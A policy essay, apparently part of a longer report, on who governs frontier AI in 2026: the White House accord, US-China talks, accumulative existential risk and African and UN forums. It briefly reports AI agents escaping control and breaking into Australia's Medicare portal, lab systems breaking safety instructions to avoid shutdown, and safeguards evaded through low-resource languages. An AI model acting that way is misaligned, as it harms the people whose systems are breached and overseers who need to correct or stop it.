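He also signed an order that day telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the new term keeps the old legal definition for now and that the president's science adviser has 60 days to draft another. Although the public had no say in how to control the technology, Trump's social media followers were polled on its name, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes favoured the new one. The order cites no other consultation.

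Fear did play an indirect part. Rugaber and colleagues report that the meeting was a response to Americans' fears about AI, and without weeks of public warnings the accord might not exist. But a president can want to calm a fear without sharing it, and a voluntary promise is an easy way to do that. Trump's remarks that day were mostly about economic growth and staying ahead of China, and those aims better explain why the accord is weak.

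The commitment also probably did not narrow the circle of those who decide. Companies made most decisions about frontier AI before 29 September, and they still do. No foreign government or citizens' group lost a power it had held the day before. The danger is that Congress will treat the accord as a substitute for legislation, which would keep the public out of decisions that a law might have opened to them.

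### Talks between Washington and Beijing

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that they planned the next round for November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' announcements, which are almost the same apart from the term "super intelligence". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

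Neither announcement of the incident channel mentions extinction, and only one of the two presidents seemed worried, though concern about accidents is the most natural explanation for such a channel. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump's repeated dismissal of any threat to humanity with Xi's remark that AI must develop under human control. Rivalry seems to have kept the agreement small. A few days later Trump explained why he had not wanted to cooperate more: "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

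Only two governments have access to the channel, but the others lose nothing by it and are probably safer, much as the hotline between Washington and Moscow made other countries safer during the Cold War. Small groups can be useful in this way even if they are poorly suited to writing treaties for the world. However, an incident can harm a third country, which would then depend on Washington or Beijing to pass on a warning.

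### Görgen's complaint

Two days after the White House signing, Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, complained that governments of the Global South were only observers. The American president had endorsed self-regulation by the same companies whose AI agents had recently escaped their control. No public authority would receive the auditors' reports or be able to punish a company. In Görgen's view, these arrangements settle who has authority over the models before anyone has decided how to contain them.

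This is accurate about who took part. All six companies that signed the commitment are American, as are the three behind the standards body. Countries outside the two leading powers could raise AI at the UN meetings held in the same weeks, but they had no part in these decisions.

Görgen's most telling example, however, is Australia, a rich American ally. In June an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. If Australia had to wait weeks, a poorer country could hardly expect to hear sooner. A remedy could follow the convention that governments adopted after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, which requires a state to notify other countries if its nuclear accident might harm them. A similar duty for AI would have to bind companies too.

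Görgen wants governments to take the loss of control more seriously and to let more countries deal with it, so his essay supports the inclusion argument. He doesn't blame fear of extinction for the exclusion, and one of his objections to the renaming order is that it contains nothing about risk.

### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025), an essay from nine months before the White House accord, makes a stronger case against existential framing. It argues that the loudest warnings come from the people building the systems, and that these warnings make them look like humanity's "reluctant guardians", who alone understand the danger and can prevent it. In this account, questions about worker surveillance or biased software turn into abstract puzzles about consciousness and control, and the role of guardian requires enormous investment,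 minimal regulation and concentrated decision-making power.

The events of September 2026 fit this account only in part. The companies that warned of disaster received a presidential endorsement of self-policing, but so did Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called the predictions irresponsible and "not grounded on science". Huang sat at Trump's right hand at the White House lunch. A company evidently didn't need to warn of catastrophe to get a seat there, and commercial importance is a simpler explanation for who did.

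O'Sullivan's evidence also conflicts with the claim about minimal regulation. He points out that President Biden's 2023 order on AI placed its strongest duties on developers of the largest models, who had to share technical information with the government. That may show too much concern with future systems, but it does not favour the companies that build them. The warnings also do not come only from people who profit, since the researchers who resigned in September gave up well-paid jobs.

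The companies' motives are hard to judge even from their own documents. Görgen reports that about 80 of the 261 pages in Anthropic's prospectus for its public share offering were about risks, including existential ones, while the company sought a valuation above $2 trillion. A sceptic could read those pages as a boast about the product's power, but companies also list risks in a prospectus because investors can sue over dangers they failed to disclose.

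O'Sullivan's point about dependence is stronger because it doesn't assume anyone is insincere. A government that takes the danger seriously but has few experts of its own has to ask the companies what to do. Hassabis made a related practical argument that industry money would be needed to attract top technical staff and pay for large-scale tests. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, warns that regulators could come to rely on companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. Governments can reduce this dependence by paying for their own experts and computing power.

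### The same fear as an argument for public control

People who fear catastrophe have also asked for measures that would reduce companies' power. In September, leaders of more than 30 countries signed a call, led by Finland and Norway, for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and incident reporting. They also proposed exploring a new international institution. Amodei's company helped to plan the private standards body, but the day before the White House lunch he took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader, according to Görgen.

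Licensing would require a developer to satisfy a public authority before releasing a dangerous model. Gruver-Barr and LaForge raise the familiar objection that this favours large companies over start-ups. A licence that applied only to the most expensive models would avoid much of that problem, since few start-ups can build them, but it would not cover dangerous systems that are cheaper to build, such as biological design tools.

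Liability makes a company pay for damage after causing it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Rugaber and colleagues quote, wants robust liability and regulation because the public currently bears the costs of unsafe decisions. The threat of paying can make a company more careful about a hacking incident, but it is a much weaker deterrent against extinction because nobody could sue afterward.

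A treaty could bring in more countries than either of these, but public control doesn't guarantee wide participation. An American licensing agency would answer to Americans, and most of the countries behind the September call are European. Komaitis supports mandatory testing but doubts that a single global institution is the right way to organise it. He prefers a network of independent institutions with their own expertise, modelled on the internet, where one organisation develops technical standards and regional ones coordinate the addresses that networks use. Such a network would widen participation only if someone funded institutions in poorer countries.

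### What a claim of danger leaves open

The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe doesn't settle whether a small or a large group should control it. Anyone who uses the claim to argue for either needs to answer further questions.

| Question | Answer that favours a small group | Answer that favours a large one |
|---|---|---|
| Is the information itself dangerous? | Yes, as with instructions for a weapon | No, as with most incident reports |
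| How soon must someone act? | Within hours | Within weeks or years |
| Who is able to prevent the disaster? | A few developers and chip makers | Many governments, because copies are everywhere |
| Will the insiders act for everyone? | Yes, and outsiders can check | No, they profit from the risk or hide mistakes |

Who should decide can depend on the decision, even for a single AI system. If an AI agent is breaking into hospital computers, the company running it should shut it down without waiting for a vote. Deciding which tests the next agent must pass takes longer, and the governments of the affected countries have good reason to take part.

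People can at least try to estimate the trade-off that secrecy involves. Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous and one agency, reviewing them in secret, misses a fifth of those. Then one new model in 100 will be dangerous and released anyway. If a foreign institute also reviews every model and independently misses a fifth of the dangerous ones, the figure falls to one in 500. But the second review also gives more people a chance to leak a model. If a leak would be as harmful as a dangerous release, sharing is still safer if it raises each model's chance of being leaked by less than 0.8 percentage points. A government could reasonably exclude a foreign institute whose security is too poor to meet that limit, while admitting others.

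## How present harms could add to catastrophic risk

Some researchers reject the choice between addressing present harms and addressing catastrophic risk because they think present harms make a catastrophe more likely. If they are right, a government that curbs disinformation, for example, also reduces existential risk, and much of the distraction objection no longer applies. But their argument relies on long causal chains, and evidence supports only parts of them.

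### Current AI as a risk factor

Toby Ord uses "existential risk factor" for a situation that may not cause an existential catastrophe by itself but makes one more likely or harder to respond to. A war between great powers, the standard example, might kill only a small share of humanity but push governments to develop more dangerous weapons.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that AI systems already in use are risk factors in this sense, even if nobody ever builds AI with human-level general intelligence. Their diagram links AI's effects on social media, cybersecurity and the relations between states, companies and citizens to dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. For example, a race between two nuclear powers to build better AI could raise tensions until one of them considers a first strike. The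 race could also tempt developers to skip safety work.

Rivalry between states affects five of the six sources of danger in the diagram, so they tentatively treat it as especially important. They call such conclusions "speculative at best", since the number of arrows doesn't show how strong each one is.

### One overwhelming event or many smaller ones

For Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, present harms mostly make some other disaster, such as a pandemic, more likely or worse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that the harms could themselves add up to an existential catastrophe. She distinguishes two hypotheses:

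- *Decisive existential risk* comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI taking control, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.
- *Accumulative existential risk* comes from many less severe disruptions that gradually weaken society's resilience, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has become routine. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and distrust prevents governments from coordinating a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

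The ending is the least convincing part of this thought experiment, because past civilisations have collapsed without permanently ruining humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why the survivors could never rebuild.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that her scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People usually resist when a technology hurts them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in 2023. Jedlička thinks a smooth slide into disaster is unlikely, but he doesn't conclude that the future is safe, since resistance can turn into violent conflict.

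The danger from accumulating harms depends heavily on how quickly a society repairs them. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100 points, AI harms remove 5 points a year, and a large cyberattack would cause collapse once resilience has fallen to 60. Without any repair, the society becomes vulnerable after 8 years. If new laws and public resistance restore 4 points a year, it becomes vulnerable after 40 years, and if they restore 5, it never does. Kasirzadeh argues that accumulating damage also weakens a society's ability to correct itself, but she leaves measuring these effects and finding the thresholds for danger to future research.

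### From disinformation to a failed response

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument about politics is specific enough to check step by step. Applied to a dangerous AI system, the argument is that AI helps to spread disinformation, which misleads and divides voters. These voters elect politicians who refuse to compromise, so the legislature can't pass laws on urgent dangers. Regulators then lack the power to oversee AI developers. When a dangerous system appears, the government responds too late, and much of the public distrusts its instructions.

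There is good evidence that AI helps false material spread. Recommendation software chooses much of what people see online, and anyone can now generate a fake video. The evidence that this changes elections is much weaker. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Russian interference in the 2016 American presidential election as an example. But in a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues surveyed Twitter users and found no meaningful relationship between how much of Russia's campaign they saw there and changes in their polarisation, attitudes or voting.

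*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) reviews similarly mixed evidence. People with similar views cluster online, but not every cluster radicalises its members. In one study, approval from other users made people more likely to express moral outrage again, although the study measured what they wrote, not how angry they felt. Li and colleagues think chatbots could have more influence than a social media feed because they can answer a person's particular objection and may remember earlier conversations. They present this as a hypothesis to test and warn against assuming that repeated use is harmful.

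Polarisation makes it harder for the US Congress to pass laws, but it was rising decades before social media existed, so AI can be at most one of its causes. Polarisation also has not stopped American states from passing AI laws.

Legislative deadlock weakens oversight because regulators get their powers and budgets from legislatures. But deadlock adds to catastrophic risk mainly when it happens in the few countries with frontier developers, chip makers or large data centres. A deadlocked parliament in Kenya could seriously harm Kenyans without much affecting the oversight of OpenAI.

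For the last step, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. In a 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues found lower infection rates where people had more trust in their government and each other. This is only a correlation, and it may not apply to AI. Controlling a pandemic takes the cooperation of millions of people, whereas shutting down an AI system might take only a company, a data centre and a regulator. Public trust would matter more if the system had spread to many private computers, or if someone had used it to start a pandemic.

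Even an uncertain causal chain can justify some effort. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a dangerous system escapes control in the next decade, and a 20% chance that governments then fail to contain it. The risk of catastrophe is 1%. If disinformation raises the chance of failure to 24%, the risk becomes 1.2%. If the chance that disinformation has this effect is only one in four, it adds 0.05 percentage points on average. Halving the chance of an escape would lower the risk by 0.5 points, ten times as much as removing the disinformation. With these numbers, fighting disinformation reduces catastrophic risk, but it would be a poor choice for someone who cared only about that risk.

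### Measures that serve both aims

People can support the same measure without agreeing about any of these causes. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law. They think policies against AI-enabled disinformation are well suited to such an agreement, because both camps want people to be able to make informed decisions.

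Some policies already have support from both organisations focused on extinction risk and those focused on present harms. In *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement, supports legal liability, closer scrutiny of AI development, and human oversight of automated decisions. The proposals on liability and scrutiny come from a policy brief by the AI Now Institute, which works mainly on present harms. The two organisations' reasons only partly overlap. Rules on training data could reduce bias and help artists get paid, but the Center also hopes they would slow "the dangerous pace of AI capabilities research".

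Incident reporting is probably the measure that best addresses both present harms and catastrophic risk. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, patients could have learned of the risk to their privacy from a prompt report, and safety researchers could have learned that an agent had got out of control. Collecting such reports from many sectors would also help test Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. She wants a network of bodies that share data on how AI harms combine, alongside central control of the most advanced AI.

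Outside audits address both present harms and catastrophic risk only if the auditors look for both. The California State Assembly's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) explains that the two technologies fail in very different ways. Decision systems make predictions from historical data and can repeat its biases, so an auditor might compare results for different groups of job applicants. Someone auditing a frontier model might instead try to make it deceive its users or help design a weapon. One law could require both audits, but they would need different tests and often different auditors.

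Liability works best when victims can show who harmed them. Kolt (2024) points out that developers don't bear the costs of diffuse harms to society. If fake videos slightly reduce everyone's trust in elections, no single voter can prove much of a loss. Liability may therefore do little about the gradual erosion that most concerns Kasirzadeh.

Some measures help with one problem and make another worse. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) gives the example of spreading AI development among more organisations, which reduces the concentration of power but may make rules harder to enforce. Similarly, a company that reads conversations to catch people planning biological attacks reduces all its users' privacy.

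### A budget with shared and competing items

Suppose an agency has £10 million and 22 engineers, and its staff propose four programmes.

| Programme | Cost | Engineers | Mainly helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | £2 million | 4 | Both |
| Outside audits | £4 million | 10 | Both |
| Checks on hiring and benefits software | £4 million | 8 | Present harms |
| Tests for loss of control | £4 million | 8 | Catastrophic risk |

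Incident reporting and audits cost £6 million and use 14 engineers, and people from both camps can support them. The remaining £4 million and 8 engineers are enough for either the software checks or the tests for loss of control, but not both. If the legislature adds another £4 million, the agency can afford all four programmes, but it still needs 8 more engineers. If it can't find them, the camps will compete for staff even though there is enough money for both programmes.

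The overlap between the two aims could also be smaller than it looks. If half the auditors check only hiring software and the other half check only frontier models, incident reporting is the only programme that serves both, and the shared part of the original budget falls from 60% to 20%.

Stix and Maas warn that agreements on vague principles can hide disagreements without producing any policy, so they recommend tying each agreement to a concrete measure. They also accept that an agreement may break down when circumstances change, because the two sides never agreed on the reasons for it.

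### Whether AI safety should include present harms

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose removing the boundary between the fields. Under their "Safety Conception", research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whatever the size of the harm. They contrast this with the "Catastrophic Conception", which limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophes from future systems. Many safety researchers follow this narrower view in practice. It reflects the field's origins, which Roytburg and Miller trace to philosophical work on existential risk by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

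Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case is partly technical. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training data contained similar material, so someone who studies one problem may learn about the other. They recommend that AI companies stop separating their "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders of AI safety support good research even if applicants don't present it as a way to prevent catastrophe.

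One worry is that work on catastrophes would then lose priority. They reply that it would still come first wherever it did more to reduce harm, but not automatically. This rule is fair, but nobody can yet reliably compare how much harm each kind of work would reduce.

Their definition also leaves out some objections to AI that don't concern harm, especially those about power, legitimacy and justice. People may think a company has no right to decide what news millions of them see, even if its choices hurt nobody. So even if one field covered every harm, the question of who should decide would remain open.

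### Harms that count only as steps towards catastrophe

Linking present harms to catastrophe could make some of them look unimportant. If harms are judged by whether they might destabilise society, harm to a small group with little power may hardly count. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social harms have existential implications, and she built her scenario from those that could affect whole systems. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively rank AI's effects on relations between states and citizens as less of a concern because surveillance leads to only one of the sources of existential risk they consider, although constant police surveillance would still harm the people being watched.

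By the same reasoning, disinformation in the United States would be more important than disinformation in Kenya, simply because the United States has frontier developers. People in poor countries could then get the lowest priority, even though the argument was meant to bring neglected harms into the discussion.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen avoid the worst version of this mistake because they describe the added existential risk as being in addition to the damage AI does now. On their account, a wrongful arrest is wrong even if it doesn't affect anyone's trust in the police. But campaigners or officials who use the link to catastrophe as their only reason to act would lose their case for protecting people if better evidence showed that the link was weak. The Safety Conception is less vulnerable to this problem because under it a harm counts even if it leads to nothing worse.

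A broader field could still neglect these harms. *AI Safety* (2024) warns that discriminatory insurance pricing and racist predictive policing could continue under the label of "safe AI". Merging the two fields would prevent that only if the tests for a safe system checked for discrimination.

### How far the word "existential" can stretch

Critics can object that "existential" stops being a useful term if it covers every serious harm. This objection has little force against slow catastrophes as such. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks already included a slow erosion of humanity's potential or core values. Kasirzadeh describes a different route to the usual outcome, an irreversible loss for humanity. The weakness in her argument is that it sets no threshold, so almost any harm could count as a step towards collapse. She also offers a weaker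 version of her hypothesis, about catastrophic risk, which is easier to defend because it doesn't require the collapse to be permanent.

The complaint is stronger against Singh and Vale's *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, a guest essay published by the AI Now Institute. They argue that whether a threat is existential depends on people's exposure and vulnerability as well as on the threat's nature. In their view, AI already creates military, economic and environmental dangers for people in the Global South that are as large and as morally significant as the predicted catastrophes. They also make the distraction objection.

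Their examples include autonomous weapons in Libya, chatbots that replace call-centre workers in the Philippines, and electronic waste that rich countries send to poorer ones. Much of their evidence on weapons concerns drones that people controlled remotely, so AI's part in the deaths is unclear. Even where AI is clearly responsible, these harms don't threaten the prospects of humanity as a whole. They deserve urgent attention anyway, but calling them existential makes it harder to distinguish recoverable disasters from permanent ones.

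Singh and Vale are right about vulnerability, though. If chatbots replaced a million call-centre workers in a rich country, most could claim unemployment benefits. The same loss in a country with weak social protection could leave families without enough to live on and might destabilise the government. A risk assessment that considers only what an AI system can do would miss this difference. Experts from the Philippines are more likely to know how much disruption their country could absorb, which is a good reason to include them even if "existential" is used in its narrower sense.

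## What excluded countries ask for, and what happened when forums were widened

Supporters of the inclusion argument tend to assume that governments with more influence over AI would use that influence to reduce catastrophic risk. Africa is a good test of this assumption because 48 of its 54 states had joined none of the seven initiatives the UN advisory body counted. So far, African governments have written about AI mostly as a source of economic growth.

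### How African governments write about AI

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. It also examines AI strategies and policy frameworks from 13 countries, plus the African Union's continental strategy. Iluobe and Selvan read each text in full because there were too few for a computer to sort reliably by topic. They then rated each government's tone, its emphasis on development and its attention to safety.

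They distinguish two kinds of safety. *Proximate* safety concerns harms from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance, biased algorithms and cybercrime. *Structural* safety concerns longer-term dangers: a few states or companies using AI to concentrate power, the weakening of democratic oversight, and advanced systems pursuing goals that conflict with human welfare. Structural safety covers more than catastrophic risk, since a company can gain too much power without causing a global catastrophe.

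All 14 strategies received a high rating for development. Nigeria, for instance, links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to become Africa's AI hub. Their safety ratings varied much more.

| Attention to safety | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

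When governments did discuss safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and job losses. Structural risks were "largely absent" from both sets of documents, although Morocco stressed the dangers of advanced AI more than any other country.

Leaders also seem to talk about safety less than their officials write about it. Of the nine countries in both sets, four had a lower safety rating for their speeches than for their strategy, one had a higher rating and four had the same. Ethiopia's rating dropped the most, from medium-high to low. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI".

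These results need some caution because the study rates only 35 statements from 11 sources, about three each, and the ratings are judgments. Without strategies from rich countries for comparison, the study can't show that African governments neglect structural risk more than others do, and Iluobe and Selvan stress that Africa is not unique in putting adoption first. The two kinds of safety are also hard to separate. Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of platforms, which are arguably structural concerns, but the study treats them as near-term ones. Counting them as structural would weaken the finding about concentrated power, but not the finding about systems that escape human control.

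One explanation is that AI safety is a luxury for a government short of hospitals and electricity. Iluobe and Selvan find this incomplete, because disinformation and job losses are already present in Africa and large technology firms help decide which issues look urgent. They want governments to pay more attention to structural risk, and say people at an effective altruism conference inspired some of their thinking.

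Lack of influence is probably part of the explanation too. A ministry in Benin can do something about mobile-phone fraud but almost nothing about how OpenAI tests its models, so it has little reason to write a strategy for the second. If so, a larger role might make governments more interested in catastrophic risk. Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, and its government has a fairly high safety rating, which fits this idea. But Kenya may have joined the network because it was already interested.

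### A safety agenda written by African researchers

African researchers have asked for much more on safety than most of their governments have. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposed a five-point plan. Its 25 authors include Adan and Abungu, whose earlier work supports the inclusion argument, and Tegawendé Bissyandé, who later joined the UN's scientific panel.

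Their definition of AI safety ranges from ethical and environmental harm to existential risk, but most of their examples are harms that have already happened. Altered audio clips and social media bots worsened ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections. OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to try to influence Ghana's presidential election. Fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate people's relatives and ask for mobile money.

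Even "loss of control" means something different here. Segun and colleagues use the phrase when discussing armed groups that might hijack AI-enabled weapons and private military contractors that use AI without oversight. A safety researcher in San Francisco would usually mean an AI system that no human can stop. Both are real concerns, but diplomats could agree on a text about "loss of control" while having different dangers in mind.

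The paper by Segun and colleagues combines the inclusion argument with a version of the distraction objection. They fear that influential states' focus on the technical side of safety will lead global rules to overlook social and economic effects, which would hurt Africa more than most regions. They propose bringing African evidence into the safety debate, and they don't ask anyone to stop working on extreme risks.

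Few African countries are ready to contribute such evidence. In an international index that the paper uses, only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity, governmental or not, on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Only Kenya had government frameworks, government actions and work by non-state groups. The data end in November 2023, so they exclude later efforts such as South Africa's 2024 draft policy framework.

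The plan asks for:

- policy based on human rights, with priority for the people most exposed to harm;
- an African AI safety institute;
- public education about AI;
- an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages;
- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security.

Two of these would also help against catastrophic risk. The institute would seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. The forum would bargain with technology companies on behalf of all 55 African Union members, whose joint request would be harder to ignore than one from Malawi alone.

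### Six reasons to care about highly capable AI

Some scholars do want Global South governments to worry about extinction. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, consider AI that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they thought likely within five to ten years. They describe six dangers:

- *Poverty:* companies in rich countries automate work, such as telemarketing, that they now send abroad.
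- *War:* AI makes armed conflict more frequent and more destructive.
- *Dictatorship:* rulers gain better surveillance, and AI systems that are less likely than people to disobey out of conscience.
- *Manipulation:* systems that know a great deal about their users win their trust and change their beliefs.
- *Culture:* training data and human feedback build Western values into systems that everyone uses.
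- *Mass death:* misaligned AI kills very many people, possibly everyone.

The first five dangers depend heavily on local conditions. In 2017, for example, Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups, and courts in many countries could do little to restrain a ruler who had better surveillance. People who know those conflicts and courts can tell a global forum things that an engineer in California doesn't know.

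Extinction is different because it would affect rich and poor countries alike. Abungu and colleagues make the usual technical argument for this risk: developers can't specify human wishes precisely, the people who rate a model's answers sometimes reward bad behaviour, and a capable system might resist shutdown to reach its goals. They add that mass death in the Global South would be particularly unjust if it came from technology that mainly benefits rich countries. This is a good reason for governments there to demand a say, but it doesn't show that they would be better at preventing the disaster.

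The paper also cites a survey suggesting that wider consultation may not produce more caution. People in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did. In Brazil, trust was much higher than understanding.

Abungu and colleagues doubt that national laws would protect these countries. People can use a virtual private network to get around a block on a foreign AI service, and the service's data centre may be on another continent. So they recommend expert groups that study highly capable AI specifically, national policies on its risks, and coalitions that put pressure on companies and Western governments while the technology is still under development.

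### Demands from civil society

Campaigners who say they speak for people in the Global South have different priorities. Two civil society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, published their demands in *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) on 3 July, three days before the UN's Geneva dialogue. They argue that AI has strengthened "neocolonial" patterns, in which poorer countries supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water to an industry that a handful of American and Chinese companies control.

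They asked the dialogue to commit to five things: an end to this "extractivism", accountability for companies, fairer global rules on data, investment in public computing power, and "common but differentiated responsibilities". The last is the principle from climate agreements that every country has duties but rich ones should do more.

The networks don't mention extinction or loss of control in any of their five demands, but they don't blame existential risk for their exclusion either. They complain instead that governments failed to confront corporate power at earlier summits.

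Some of these demands could still affect catastrophic risk. If differentiated responsibilities applied to frontier AI, the United States and China would have to pay for most safety testing, which seems fair because their companies build nearly all the leading models. Universities in poorer countries could use public computing power to examine models independently, but it would also create more places where someone could train or modify a dangerous one.

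### What the wider forums discussed

In 2026, four gatherings gave many more countries a chance to raise such demands. Counting how many of their main topics were about safety or control gives a rough comparison. At Bletchley Park in 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk.

| Forum in 2026 | Who took part | Topics mainly about safety or control | Result |
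|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi summit, February | More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration | 1 of 7 working groups | Voluntary declaration |
| UN scientific panel, July report | 40 experts from 37 countries | 2 of 8 main findings | Assessment without recommendations |
| Geneva dialogue, July | 163 delegations | 1 of 4 themes | Summary by the two chairs |
| UN meetings in New York, September | 128 delegations raised AI | No single agenda | Speeches, and a call that 22 leaders signed |

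Headings are a crude measure of what a session covers. One on "trustworthy AI" may be entirely about biased software, and one on human rights may cover autonomous weapons.

### New Delhi: a broad agenda and a voluntary text

India was the first country in the Global South to host a summit in the series that began at Bletchley. It organised the work around seven subjects, with safe and trusted AI alongside skills, social inclusion, efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic development.

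Both the United States and China endorsed the closing declaration, which was a diplomatic success because the United States and Britain had refused to sign the previous year's text in Paris. Agreement was easier to reach because the declaration was voluntary. At the same summit, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI altogether.

As host, India could set the agenda, but it had no authority over frontier developers. Several companies promised to share data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Those promises responded to demands from poorer countries, but the companies decided what to offer.

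### The UN panel: what 40 experts could agree on

The UN's scientific panel is a better test of whether a varied group plays down catastrophic risk, because its members had to agree on a text. Eight of the 40 members come from African countries and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. The United States and China have two each. These figures overstate the geographic spread a little, since some members work elsewhere. Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, teaches at Princeton.

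The General Assembly appointed the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel wrote its first report in about a month and a half. It warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It added that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that some systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid shutdown.

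The report gave at least as much space to present harms. Its summary covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, deaths linked to chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs, disinformation and cyberattacks. Four of the eight main findings are about who builds AI, who benefits and what countries need before they can use it well.

According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the launch, Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel, said that 40 people from different contexts don't drift towards the most alarming claim, and that the report is "the minimum we all agree on". The report still warns of catastrophe, even though consensus can weaken a text, as critics of wide forums fear.

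That counts against the suspicion that only a small Western circle takes the danger seriously. Cremer and Kemp had suggested that such a circle might be overrating AI compared with other risks. The panel wasn't asked to compare AI with climate change, so it can't settle that question. Its other co-chair is Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known people warning about loss of control, and his presence may have mattered more than the panel's range of nationalities.

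The report also links poorer countries' concerns to safety, a link that a narrower group might have missed. Models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. This is unfair to speakers of those languages, and it is also a weakness in the safeguards, because an attacker anywhere can translate a dangerous request into one of them. Tests in 25 African languages could therefore protect people outside Africa too.

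A government that runs an open-weight model itself can keep sensitive data at home, and the developer can't cut it off. That matters because in June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI rates a developer's ability to prevent misuse of an open-weight model as "almost none". A country that wants both independence and strict safeguards can't fully have either at present.

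The panel has no power over companies and no right to inspect their models. It found that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. It also makes no policy recommendations. When a journalist asked why it hadn't proposed an international body to examine models before release, Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise its work. Ressa said that the "prescribing" would happen the following week in Geneva.

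### Geneva: nearly everyone at the table

Governments, companies, civil society and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva dialogue, which ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia chaired. The United Nations announced four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, the divide between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The dialogue did not prescribe anything. The next session will be in New York in May 2027.

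In interviews just before the meeting, the people in charge described the problem differently. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (Kawamori) reports that Bengio repeated his warning about catastrophic harm. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian chair, said developing countries worried about falling so far behind that they could never catch up. Egriselda López, the Salvadoran chair, said some countries still struggle with internet connections.

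A government can have all these worries at once, but they lead to different requests. It might ask for tests and inspections because it fears catastrophe, while fear of falling behind leads it to ask for computers, training and money. The meeting's two days and four themes left room for both, mainly because nobody had to choose between them.

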